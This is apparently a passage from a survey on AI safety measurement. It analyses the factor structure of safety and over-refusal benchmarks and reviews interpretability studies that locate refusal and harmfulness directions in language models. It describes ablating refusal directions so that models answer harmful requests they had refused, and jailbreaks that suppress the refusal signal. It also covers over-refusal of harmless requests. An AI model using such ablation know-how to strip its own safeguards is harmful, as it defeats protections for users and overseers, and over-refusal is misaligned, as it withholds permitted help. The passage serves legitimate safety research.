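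*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* is broader, with eight benchmarks on harmful requests, truthfulness and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that look harmful). The researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the eight estimates for 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm but at only 0.01 with truthfulness.

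### Copyright, over-refusal and truthfulness

Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, not only on its tendency to refuse. In HarmBench, the factors for direct requests and requests in context correlated at 0.785, but the copyright factor correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without the copyright items. One dimension scored 0.293 and two scored 0.278, where lower is better. The advantage of two dimensions fell from 0.064 to 0.015, and this remaining advantage raises the probability for a typical response from about 74.6% to 75.7%.

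The two-dimensional model still did better in all five splits, so the gap is probably not an accident of which responses the researchers held out. But they compared it with a two-parameter one-dimensional model, which lets each item have its own discrimination. On the full HarmBench data, that type of model had scored 0.470, far worse than the 0.330 of a simpler model in which all items discriminate equally. The simpler model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the poor score suggests a fitting problem, which could also account for part of the remaining 0.015 gap. The researchers chose the two-parameter model because it is a special case of their two-dimensional model, and they do not claim to have found two distinct attributes. Without copyright, HarmBench is close to one-dimensional, and the evidence for a second dimension is weak.

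The HarmBench and MultiJail results both suggest that models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse the others. Seven factors for HarmBench's seven topics, such as cybercrime and misinformation, predicted responses hardly better (0.255) than three factors for the types of request. Apart from copyright, most topics correlated at between 0.65 and 0.85. In MultiJail, after accounting for overall ability, the leftover correlation between two items averaged 0.027 if they concerned the same kind of harm and 0.004 if they didn't. Researchers usually worry only about values above 0.2. MultiJail has no copyright or truthfulness items, so it can't support a conclusion about safety in general.

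OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal by giving models credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Ability on it correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests. Those two correlated with each other at 0.89. The negative correlations don't require another dimension, since the benchmarks can lie at opposite ends of the same one. That dimension is then how readily a model refuses, which raises scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and lowers them on OR-Bench-Hard.

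This matters when averaging the scores. The three benchmarks had a mean correlation of −0.18 with OR-Bench-Hard scored in the usual way, and 0.78 with its scores reversed. A plain average therefore cancels much of what the three have in common, while an average dominated by refusal benchmarks gives higher scores to models that refuse everything more often. MultiJail may have a milder form of this problem. A model that rated its 315 requests for ambiguity classified 45 as benign or open to a benign reading, and an overly strict model can earn credit for refusing those too.

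The correlation of 0.01 between refusal strictness and truthfulness is also hard to interpret, because one of the two benchmarks that define the truthfulness factor is about refusal. TruthfulQA checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, but Do-Not-Answer is a collection of requests that models should refuse. The correlation between TruthfulQA and another refusal benchmark, AHB, was −0.56, possibly because TruthfulQA's automatic scoring compares answers with reference answers, which a refusal is unlikely to resemble. The data show that truthfulness and refusal are not interchangeable, but they don't show that the two are unrelated.

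### Sixty-one configurations of sixteen models

The 61 test-takers in the MultiJail study are 16 models from five developers, most of them run at four randomness settings. Two configurations of the same model differed in estimated ability by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.465 for configurations of different models with similar failure rates. Repeating a model four times makes the evidence look stronger than it is, though it doesn't create a factor, because the correlations between items stay roughly the same. A correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.67 with 61 independent test-takers, but 0.01 to 0.80 with 16.

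The researchers refit their IRT model to the 16 models at one setting each, and no model moved by more than one place in the ability ranking. They did not report a new factor analysis, so it isn't known whether the ratio of 7.37 would hold.

A few unusual models can also produce a strong factor. Eight of the 61 configurations were Grok models without step-by-step reasoning, which gave unsafe responses to 35% of the English requests. Most other configurations failed on 2% to 12% of requests across all languages. If failure rates for theft and self-harm were unrelated within each group, but the eight Grok configurations were four standard deviations worse than the other 53 on both, the two rates would correlate at about 0.65 across all 61. Repeating the factor analysis without Grok would show how much Grok contributes to the factor.

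The HarmBench study has a related weakness, since its 81 models also cluster by developer, and models from one developer share training methods. To test whether this mattered, the study compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of equal estimated ability. When it used a single ability for all of HarmBench, 13 items showed differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that the developer still mattered, but only one item did when it used a separate ability for each type of request. No items showed DIF between closed and open models, even though their pass rates were 78% and 51%.

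An invented example shows how a single score can create such differences. Model A passes 90% of ordinary harmful requests and 50% of copyright requests, and model B passes 80% of both. If a quarter of the items concern copyright, both models score 80% overall. When a researcher matches them on that total, the copyright items seem to favour B and the rest A. Matching the models separately on each type of request removes these differences.

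The drop from 13 items to one therefore fits the idea that HarmBench combines several abilities, but doesn't independently prove it. The researchers estimated the separate abilities from the same items they were testing, so a real difference between developers on copyright, for example, could be counted as a difference in copyright ability. Shared training methods may also have inflated the original count of 13.

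### Different standards for counting

The MultiJail study cites a Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin (KMO) value of 0.942 as strong evidence for one dimension. KMO, which has a maximum of 1, measures whether the items share enough variance for factor analysis to be worthwhile, not how many factors there are. A test with two sets of 20 items, with correlations of 0.8 within each set and zero between them, has a KMO of 0.996 even though it measures two unrelated things.

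The ratio of the first two eigenvalues is more relevant, but a high ratio can still hide a second factor. Suppose that a long test has two factors that correlate at φ, with equal numbers of equally good items for each. The two largest eigenvalues are then in a ratio of about

(1 + φ) / (1 − φ)

A ratio of 3 corresponds to φ = 0.5, so two abilities that share only a quarter of their variance could reach the threshold. The observed ratios of 7.37 and 3.31 correspond to φ = 0.76 and φ = 0.54. HarmBench's direct requests and requests in context, with φ = 0.785, would give a ratio of 8.3. HarmBench without copyright would therefore easily count as one-dimensional by the MultiJail study's standard, even though two dimensions predicted its held-out responses better than one.

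These results don't contradict each other. A high ratio means that one number summarises the responses well, but a second number can still improve held-out prediction. With enough data it nearly always will, so the size of the improvement matters more than whether there is one.

The lower ratio on XSafety could also be partly noise, because the researchers collected only one response per request there. In their simulation of a one-dimensional test, the first component explained 24% of the variance with one response per request and 73% with ten.

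Another statistic from MultiJail is evidence against a strict single dimension. If configurations differed only in overall ability, they should mostly agree on which kinds of harm are hardest to refuse. The paper reports a Kendall's W of 0.465 for this agreement, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.46 between two configurations. But noise would also lower this figure, as would differences in how sharply the items distinguish between configurations.

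The researchers applied several criteria to the eight benchmarks, and all of them indicated more than one dimension. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. The researchers also fitted IRT models to all 5,055 items that varied across the 134 language models, without first combining the items into benchmark scores. A second dimension improved the log-likelihood of held-out language models by 14,718, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters, was best with two dimensions. The researchers regard "at least two" as their robust conclusion, so the contextual harm factor, which rests on only two benchmarks, is less certain than the other two factors.

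### When benchmarks with the same label disagree

A broader comparison found that safety benchmarks with similar stated aims often rank models differently, which raises doubts about the labels they share. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable. They then gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label and checked whether these ranked the models in the same order. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning mostly did. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between rankings varied widely and were often close to zero or negative.

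Responses to single items showed a similar pattern. Desai and colleagues took pairs of benchmarks and predicted the responses from either one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. Among pairs with the same label, using separate abilities raised the AUROC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The gain was largest, at 0.062, when one benchmark measured refusal and the other over-refusal. This doesn't establish whether refusal and over-refusal are two dimensions, because the shared-ability model can't represent two benchmarks that lie at opposite ends of one scale.

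Some safety benchmarks seem to measure capability instead. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people is strong, given only that they go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information, so a model can answer wrongly because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

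The format of a test also affected how it ranked models. A multiple-choice refusal test's rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests with free answers. Across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label. Desai and colleagues point out that weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are bad, since a concept such as bias may have many parts.

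*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared how much prompts and scoring methods affect safety scores. Thirteen open models answered the prompts from five harmful-request benchmarks, and the responses were scored with all five benchmarks' methods. Changing the scoring method shifted a model's rate of unsafe responses more (median standard deviation 0.155) than changing the prompts did (0.099), although this held for only eight of the 13 models. In the most extreme case, the responses to one benchmark's prompts were 97% unsafe by its own scoring method and about 12% unsafe by another benchmark's.

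They also compared how similarly the benchmarks ranked models on particular harms. If the kind of harm mattered more than the choice of benchmark, the numbers in the first column below would be higher than those in the second.

| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Illegal activity | 0.78 | 0.80 |
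| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

It was higher for only four of ten kinds of harm, and never by more than 0.03. A factor analysis of any one of these benchmarks would probably produce a strong general factor, but for privacy much of it would be specific to that benchmark. The sample may also exaggerate how similar different harms are, because three of the 13 models had been modified to stop them refusing, and two of these were among the four least safe in every ranking.

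The MultiJail result also comes from one set of requests and one main judge. The result probably doesn't depend much on the judge, since two other models agreed with it on at least 94% of a sample of 9,450 responses. It is less clear how much the result depends on the requests, since the ratio is lower on XSafety.

### From many models to one mechanism

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* concludes that each model refuses different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. Its two main reasons are the dominant factor and earlier interpretability experiments in which a single direction controlled refusal. The paper also acknowledges that other researchers have found weaker, secondary directions.

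The dominant factor is weak evidence that safety concepts inside a model are one-dimensional, because separate mechanisms can also produce it, even if their strengths are only loosely correlated across models. Suppose every model had 18 unconnected mechanisms, one for each kind of harm in MultiJail, and developers who invested more in safety training strengthened all of them. If the strengths of any two mechanisms correlated at 0.8 across models, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 17 × 0.8 = 14.6 and each of the others would be 0.2, a ratio of 73. A correlation of about 0.26 would be enough for a ratio of 7.37.

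Developers plausibly train their models against many harms together. The benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied all take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers, and a developer with such a policy has reason to train its models against all the harms it lists.

The small leftover correlations in MultiJail are better evidence for the paper's conclusion, although the paper uses them only to rule out a distortion from high refusal rates. If each kind of harm had its own mechanism, and these varied somewhat independently, a model with an unusually weak mechanism for theft would fail several theft requests that we would expect it to refuse given its overall ability, so theft items would have leftover correlations with each other. Since the leftover correlations were close to zero, any separate mechanisms would have to strengthen and weaken almost together across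 models. They could do so in a sample of only 16 models from five developers, and noise in the responses to single items would also hide some of the correlation.

Finding one factor is therefore only weak evidence for a shared mechanism. If the chance of finding one factor were 95% with a shared mechanism and 70% with separate mechanisms, finding it would multiply the odds of a shared mechanism by about 1.4.

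Finding a separate factor across models also doesn't show that there is a separate mechanism inside them. Even if every model used the same single mechanism for all refusals, HarmBench's copyright scores would still vary separately because some models have memorised more text than others.

The interpretability experiments are more relevant because they test how changing something inside one model affects its refusals. But they require access to a model's activations, and the factor analysis covers only closed models, so the two lines of evidence come from different models.

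One could test the idea more directly by training several copies of a single model, each to comply with only one kind of harmful request. If a copy trained to help with fraud also stopped refusing requests about weapons, that would support a shared mechanism in that model. Differences between developers could not explain the result, because all the copies would come from the same developer.

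## Refusal: one direction, several, or a cone

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference-in-means direction from harmful and harmless instructions. Ablating this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

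"Mediated" is a causal claim. The experiments support claim (c), that one direction is enough to change the behaviour, at least for ordinary harmful and harmless requests. They don't show that no other direction would work, or that refusal is a single thing inside the model. Suppose an early layer represents dangerous topics along one direction, and a later layer uses that information to represent refusal along another. Ablating either direction would stop refusals and adding either would cause them, so both would pass the test.

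The two sets of instructions also differed in harmfulness. *Minionese* (2026) describes how Zhao and colleagues later found a direction for harmfulness separate from the one for refusal. The comparison left out requests that models decline for other reasons, such as missing information. It also left open whether the same direction works in other languages or after further training.

### Concept cones

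Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by numerical optimisation instead of subtracting mean activations. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests it had refused, without changing its responses to harmless ones.

The optimised directions had fewer side effects than the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to contain something besides refusal.

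They then searched for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. An n-dimensional cone starts from n perpendicular unit vectors, b₁ to bₙ, and contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Every direction in the cone must have both refusal properties. The definition excludes negative coefficients because moving backwards along a refusal direction makes refusal less likely. In two dimensions, a cone is a quarter of a plane, like the region between north and east on a map.

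Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. As they added dimensions, the weakest directions in the cone became less effective, and this happened faster in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

A cone doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose an activation is (1, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever the two entries sum to more than 1.5. Ablating (1, 0) turns the harmful activation into (0, 1), whose sum is 1, so the model answers. Ablating (0, 1) or any direction in between also brings the sum below 1.5. Adding twice any of these directions to the harmless activation gives a sum of at least 2, so the model refuses. The whole quarter-plane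 is therefore a concept cone, even though the model's decision depends on a single number.

If there were five entries instead of two, ablating one edge of the cone would remove only a fifth of the sum. The edges would then be the weakest part of the cone and would weaken with each added dimension, much as Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

### Perpendicular but not independent

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers compute with whatever earlier layers leave in the residual stream. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions u and v are representationally independent if, at every layer studied,

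cos(x, u) = cos(x with v ablated, u)

cos(x, v) = cos(x with u ablated, v)

where x is the activation at that layer. In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere in the model.

They found several refusal directions that nearly met this condition, both with each other and with the difference in means. Directions found later in the search stopped fewer refusals, but still more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference in means. Changes to the input text could also weaken the first of these directions, so it isn't confined to activations that no text produces.

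Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their results point to several independent signals, but these could all feed one decision, as the two entries do in the example above. Their search may also have missed some mechanisms. They trained every direction to reproduce the same set of responses, which they acknowledge may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

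### What safety training adds

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared a model's activations before and after safety training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests in various disguises, and at each layer they fitted the best linear approximation to the change:

activation after training ≈ W × activation before training + b

If training had no effect, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every activation unchanged. Pan and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to W − I. This gives perpendicular directions, ranked by how much each contributes to the change from training.

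Under ordinary fine-tuning, one direction accounted for nearly all of the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed then rose and peaked around layer 20. In later layers, the largest direction predicted well whether the model would refuse, and removing layer 25's largest direction eliminated the model's newly gained ability to refuse.

Smaller directions had narrower roles. One at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical" and made refusal less likely. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts, and made refusal more likely. These interpretations are tentative because Pan and colleagues illustrate them with a single handcrafted prompt. The evidence for a third direction is better, because removing it stopped the model from refusing one family of disguised requests but not the others.

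This method only detects what training changed, so it would miss any ability to recognise toxic content that the model already had. The training data also contained several styles of disguise, so it isn't surprising that some learned directions are specific to one style. The study therefore shows that safety training can add several components to refusal, and that one of them dominates.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

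Models also decline safe requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built 11 sets of prompts from four public datasets. Seven sets concern safety, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four contain incomplete requests, requests with no definite answer, requests for things the model can't do, and questions that treat the model as a person. For each set, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones.

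Joad and colleagues describe the typical cosine between two directions as 0.4 to 0.6. Averaging their published values for Gemma 2 9B by type of refusal gives a clearer picture:

| Pair of directions | Average cosine | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Both about safety | 0.71 | 0.39 to 0.92 |
| Both about missing information or ability | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.80 |
| One of each | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.72 |

The 32-prompt samples are large enough for these comparisons. When Joad and colleagues drew new samples from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 with each other. Correcting for that much noise would raise a cosine of 0.50 only to about 0.51. The agreement is somewhat inflated for the smallest categories because their samples overlap. There are only 50 hate-speech prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14. Removing this inflation probably wouldn't change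 the overall pattern.

The benign prompts are a bigger problem, because ten of the 11 directions take them from the same pool. Suppose that two refused sets and the benign pool have mean activations a₁, a₂ and b, and that these are unrelated, so that all three are perpendicular and of length 1. Then

(a₁ − b)·(a₂ − b) = b·b = 1

Each difference has length √2, so the cosine between them is 0.5. Two kinds of refusal with nothing in common could therefore have a cosine in the middle of the typical range. Real activations won't fit this example exactly, but a cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence that two kinds of refusal share anything.

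The shared pool doesn't explain why the directions form two groups. Differences in style between datasets could contribute, but the type of refusal seems to matter more. The direction from the CoCoNot dataset's safety set has an average cosine of 0.85 with the directions from SorryBench's four safety sets, but only 0.64 with those from the other four CoCoNot sets. The source dataset also appears to have some effect, since the SorryBench directions average only 0.48 with those same four CoCoNot directions.

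Joad and colleagues compared a direction from a large pool of harmful and benign prompts with one from the XSTest dataset, which pairs harmful requests with harmless lookalikes. Both directions contrasted refused harmful requests with answered benign ones, but their average cosine was 0.70. Changing the dataset can therefore lower the cosine about as much as changing the safety topic, which is a reason for caution about the differences among safety refusals.

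They also compared harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused with harmless prompts it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual harmful-versus-harmless direction, so the usual direction may reflect recognition of harm as much as refusal itself.

### One trade-off, different reasons

Despite these differences, steering along almost any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Stronger steering made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones, depending on the direction.

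Similar results are to be expected when a model refuses nearly everything, so lower strengths are more informative. At a strength of 30, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced almost the same trade-off, with 100% and 66%, but needed a strength of 60. The direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B was an exception, as it left both rates close to their starting value of 50%.

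One possible explanation is that the 11 directions for Gemma have a component in common, so steering along any of them also pushes the activations along that component. The cosine of each direction with their average is between 0.57 and 0.96. Part of the common component comes from the shared benign pool, so we can't conclude from the cosines alone that it is what causes refusal.

The reason given for refusing did change with the direction. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, all of its refusals of harmful requests cited its own limitations, for instance that it was an AI and could not steal money. Along the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its refusals cited an unclear request. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3 8B. Gemma's refusals mostly cited its own limitations along three of the 11 directions, but Llama's most common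 reason was safety along two of these and an unclear request along the third.

Ablation separated the types of refusal more clearly. Removing a safety direction from Gemma nearly eliminated refusals in most of the safety sets, but the model still refused 34% to 45% of requests that lacked information or needed abilities it didn't have. Joad and colleagues put the remaining refusal rate at roughly 30% to 50% across models, although for incomplete requests it was as low as 11% in Llama and 15% in Qwen. They chose these test prompts because Gemma refused them, so the other two models may not have refused all of them before ablation.

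A second test used only prompts that each model had refused before ablation. It shows how much the separation depends on the model:

| Model | Safety refusals stopped | Other refusals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 92.4% | 75.7% |

The ablation results are also less stable than the cosines. The direction in this table came from WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and benign prompts, and ablating it stopped 75.8% of all refusals in Gemma. Ablating a direction from a different sample of WildGuardMix stopped only 1.8%. In Qwen, ablating directions from five random mixtures of all 11 sets stopped between 17% and 64%. It isn't clear why the choice of prompts matters so much when repeated samples give nearly parallel directions. So a failed ablation is weak evidence that a kind of refusal has its own mechanism.

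Joad and colleagues looked for shared components using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned collection. For each of the 11 sets, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 latents by how much more often each one was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 latents were in the top 1,000 for every set. Others were specific to a few sets, such as latents for harassment or requests to transcribe audio.

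The shared core may be smaller than this overlap suggests. Few latents are active at any one token, so a list of 1,000 could include many that hardly distinguish the two groups of prompts. The steering results are stronger evidence. Adding the average of the top ten latents for a set reproduced the usual trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests, while random latents had much weaker effects.

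### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of a shared benign pool by giving each refused prompt its own control. They wrote 213 groups of four prompts on the same topic and in similar words. One prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fact about an invented person, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide. The other two are controls, each of which changes one of those requests as little as possible to make it answerable.

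In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Unrelated directions computed without a shared pool should have a cosine similarity near zero, so this is better evidence of a common component than the 0.4 to 0.6 that Joad and colleagues found. However, choosing the most similar layer favours high values, and the prompts were clear-cut cases, since all six models had to refuse both requests and answer both controls.

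Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each unit-length direction lies along the common direction halfway between them. This adds no new evidence, because the projection of two unit vectors onto their halfway line follows from their cosine c:

projection = √((1 + c)/2)

Even perpendicular directions would have a projection of 0.71.

Probes transferred better from safety refusals to refusals from ignorance than in the other direction, a difference that cosine similarity cannot show. Probes trained on safety refusals and their controls identified refusals from ignorance with 81% to 86% accuracy, about as well as they identified new safety refusals. Probes trained on refusals from ignorance reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. Some of the gap may come from a shift in the scores, since accuracy depends on the threshold. A probe trained on both kinds of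 refusal had an AUROC about 0.45 higher than with shuffled labels.

Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In the last layer of one model, the common direction favours words like "sorry" over words like "sure", while the difference between the two directions separates words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words such as "presently". The component specific to refusals from ignorance also becomes prominent only in the final layers. But the asymmetry between the probes already appears in early layers, so the model seems to represent some of the reason for refusing well before it produces the words.

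### One control with several components

Refusal is therefore one-dimensional mainly in the sense of claim (c). In most of the cases tested, pushing along one direction makes a model more or less likely to refuse, whatever the reason for refusing. Several components underlie this behaviour, and they respond to different features of the request and affect the reason the model gives. One probe may still be enough to detect different kinds of refusal, as claim (b) requires, but its training data must cover those kinds, as the results from the probe trained only on refusals from ignorance show.

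Replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts are a hard test of how far this control extends, because these people are usually expressing distress rather than asking for anything harmful. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and then tested the directions on three collections of social media posts.

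The directions predicted which posts a model would explicitly refuse to discuss, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. Other models refused too rarely to support a firm conclusion. In gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC for refusals of any kind was 0.83 on one collection and 0.49 on another, but each figure is based on only about 20 refusals.

Ablating the direction confirmed that it helps cause these refusals. On samples with many refused posts, Phi-4-mini's explicit refusal rate fell from 20–31% to less than 1%, while ablating a random direction had little effect. But Phi-4-mini still failed to engage with 10–19% of the posts, for example by only referring the person elsewhere. In Llama, ablation removed almost all of these less explicit refusals too.

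Goel and colleagues had another language model check each reply for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving false information. After ablation, the models refused less often, but the share of replies with at least one fault rose in five of six comparisons, including from 45% to 71% for Phi-4-mini's replies to Reddit posts. The models also mentioned the risk of suicide or self-harm less often, which suggests that the direction carries some information about risk as well as the tendency to refuse.

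Instructions written with clinicians worked much better, generally reducing both refusals and faults. They also weakened the activations along the refusal direction. When Goel and colleagues added back the lost amount in Phi-4-mini, refusals of Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a fault. In Llama, adding it back did not restore refusals at all, so the instructions must also have reduced refusals in some other way.

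## Harmfulness and toxicity

Refusal is something a model does. Harmfulness is a judgement about a request or the possible consequences of answering it. Toxicity is a property of text such as insults, threats and obscenities. The three often occur together because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, some of which ask for toxic text, but each can occur without the others.

| Request | Harmful | Toxic wording | Usual response |
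|---|---|---|---|
| Polite request for instructions to make a bomb | Yes | No | Refusal |
| Request for a cake recipe, full of swear words | No | Yes | Answer |
| Request to explain why a quoted insult is offensive | No | Only in the quotation | Answer, or a mistaken refusal |
| Question about who will win an election in 2050 | No | No | Refusal for lack of information |

If a researcher compares rude, dangerous requests that a model refuses with polite, safe ones that it answers, the resulting direction could represent rudeness, danger, or refusal.

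### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the structure of a chat prompt to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. A chat prompt usually has a few tokens after the user's instruction that mark where it ends. When the researchers left these out, models refused harmful instructions much less often, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore recorded activations at both the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt.

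Harmful instructions that a model refuses and harmless ones that it answers form two clusters of activations, but the clusters differ in both harmfulness and refusal. To find out which difference separates the clusters, Zhao and colleagues looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful instructions it answered and harmless ones it refused. At the last token of the instruction, the harmful instructions it answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and the harmless ones it refused lay closer to the harmless cluster. At the last token of the prompt, instructions clustered by whether the model went on to refuse.

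They computed a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at the final token. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar cosine, 0.16, for GPT-OSS. These low cosines are weak evidence by themselves, especially since the two directions come from different tokens.

The causal evidence is better. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusal rates can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether an instruction could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". Recognising harm leads to "Certainly" in this task, while producing a word of refusal leads to "No".

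| Instruction | No steering | Steering with harmfulness | Adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (subtracted) | No |

The unchanged "No" for the cake is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because a direction with no effect would give the same result. The bomb result is more informative because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what we would expect if the direction made the request seem more harmful.

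In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may only make words like "No" and "Sorry" more likely. This weakens the claim that the direction represents refusal, but not the case for a separate harmfulness direction, because that one produced refusals in one setting and "Certainly" in the other.

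The harmfulness and refusal signals also changed separately without steering. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal, suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged too. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to couple the two directions, instead describes jailbreaks as suppressing both.

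A probe's score can also depend on which token's activation it reads. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) studied jailbreak prompts that a harm probe missed at the final token. Wherever the original harmful request could be located in the prompt, the probe detected it there. However, the probe's highest score over all tokens also exceeded the threshold for every harmless prompt in XSTest, so a high score at an earlier token doesn't by itself show that the model recognised harm.

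### Fifty-five probes, one dominant direction

Even if harmfulness is separate from refusal, it could still have several parts. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about harmfulness.

One study trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, data theft and weapons. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts from the CategoricalHarmfulQA dataset and ten safe prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The main experiments used the outputs of the attention blocks in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before the model adds them to the residual stream.

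Shah and colleagues then put the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁ to σ₅₅, in decreasing order. Each squared value is the "energy" along one direction. The effective rank K is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

In every layer except the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the energy (K = 1 at τ = 0.95). They concluded that the harmfulness subspace is low-rank.

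This result depends on a choice that is easy to miss. The formula uses the weight vectors as they are, without first subtracting their mean. Suppose that all 55 have the same length and that every pair has the same cosine c. The largest direction's share is then

(1 + 54c) / 55

which reaches 95% when c is about 0.95. The probes are then nearly parallel, but subtracting their mean removes what they have in common and leaves 54 equally large directions. Covering 95% of the remaining energy takes 52 of them. The same probes therefore have an effective rank of 1 before centring and 52 after it.

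The uncentred result shows that one vector approximates nearly all the probes, but that vector may not represent harmfulness. All the harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the safe ones from another, so any difference in style between the datasets would affect all 55 probes. If the probes shared the same ten safe prompts, peculiarities of those prompts would also affect every probe.

Several results suggest that the common direction at least partly represents something other than harmfulness. The probes were about 90% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but when Shah and colleagues combined them to separate harmful requests in HarmBench from school mathematics problems, accuracy averaged 65% across layers. They also listed the words from another dataset that scored highest on each probe. A weapons probe at layer 16 and a data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their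 top ten words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

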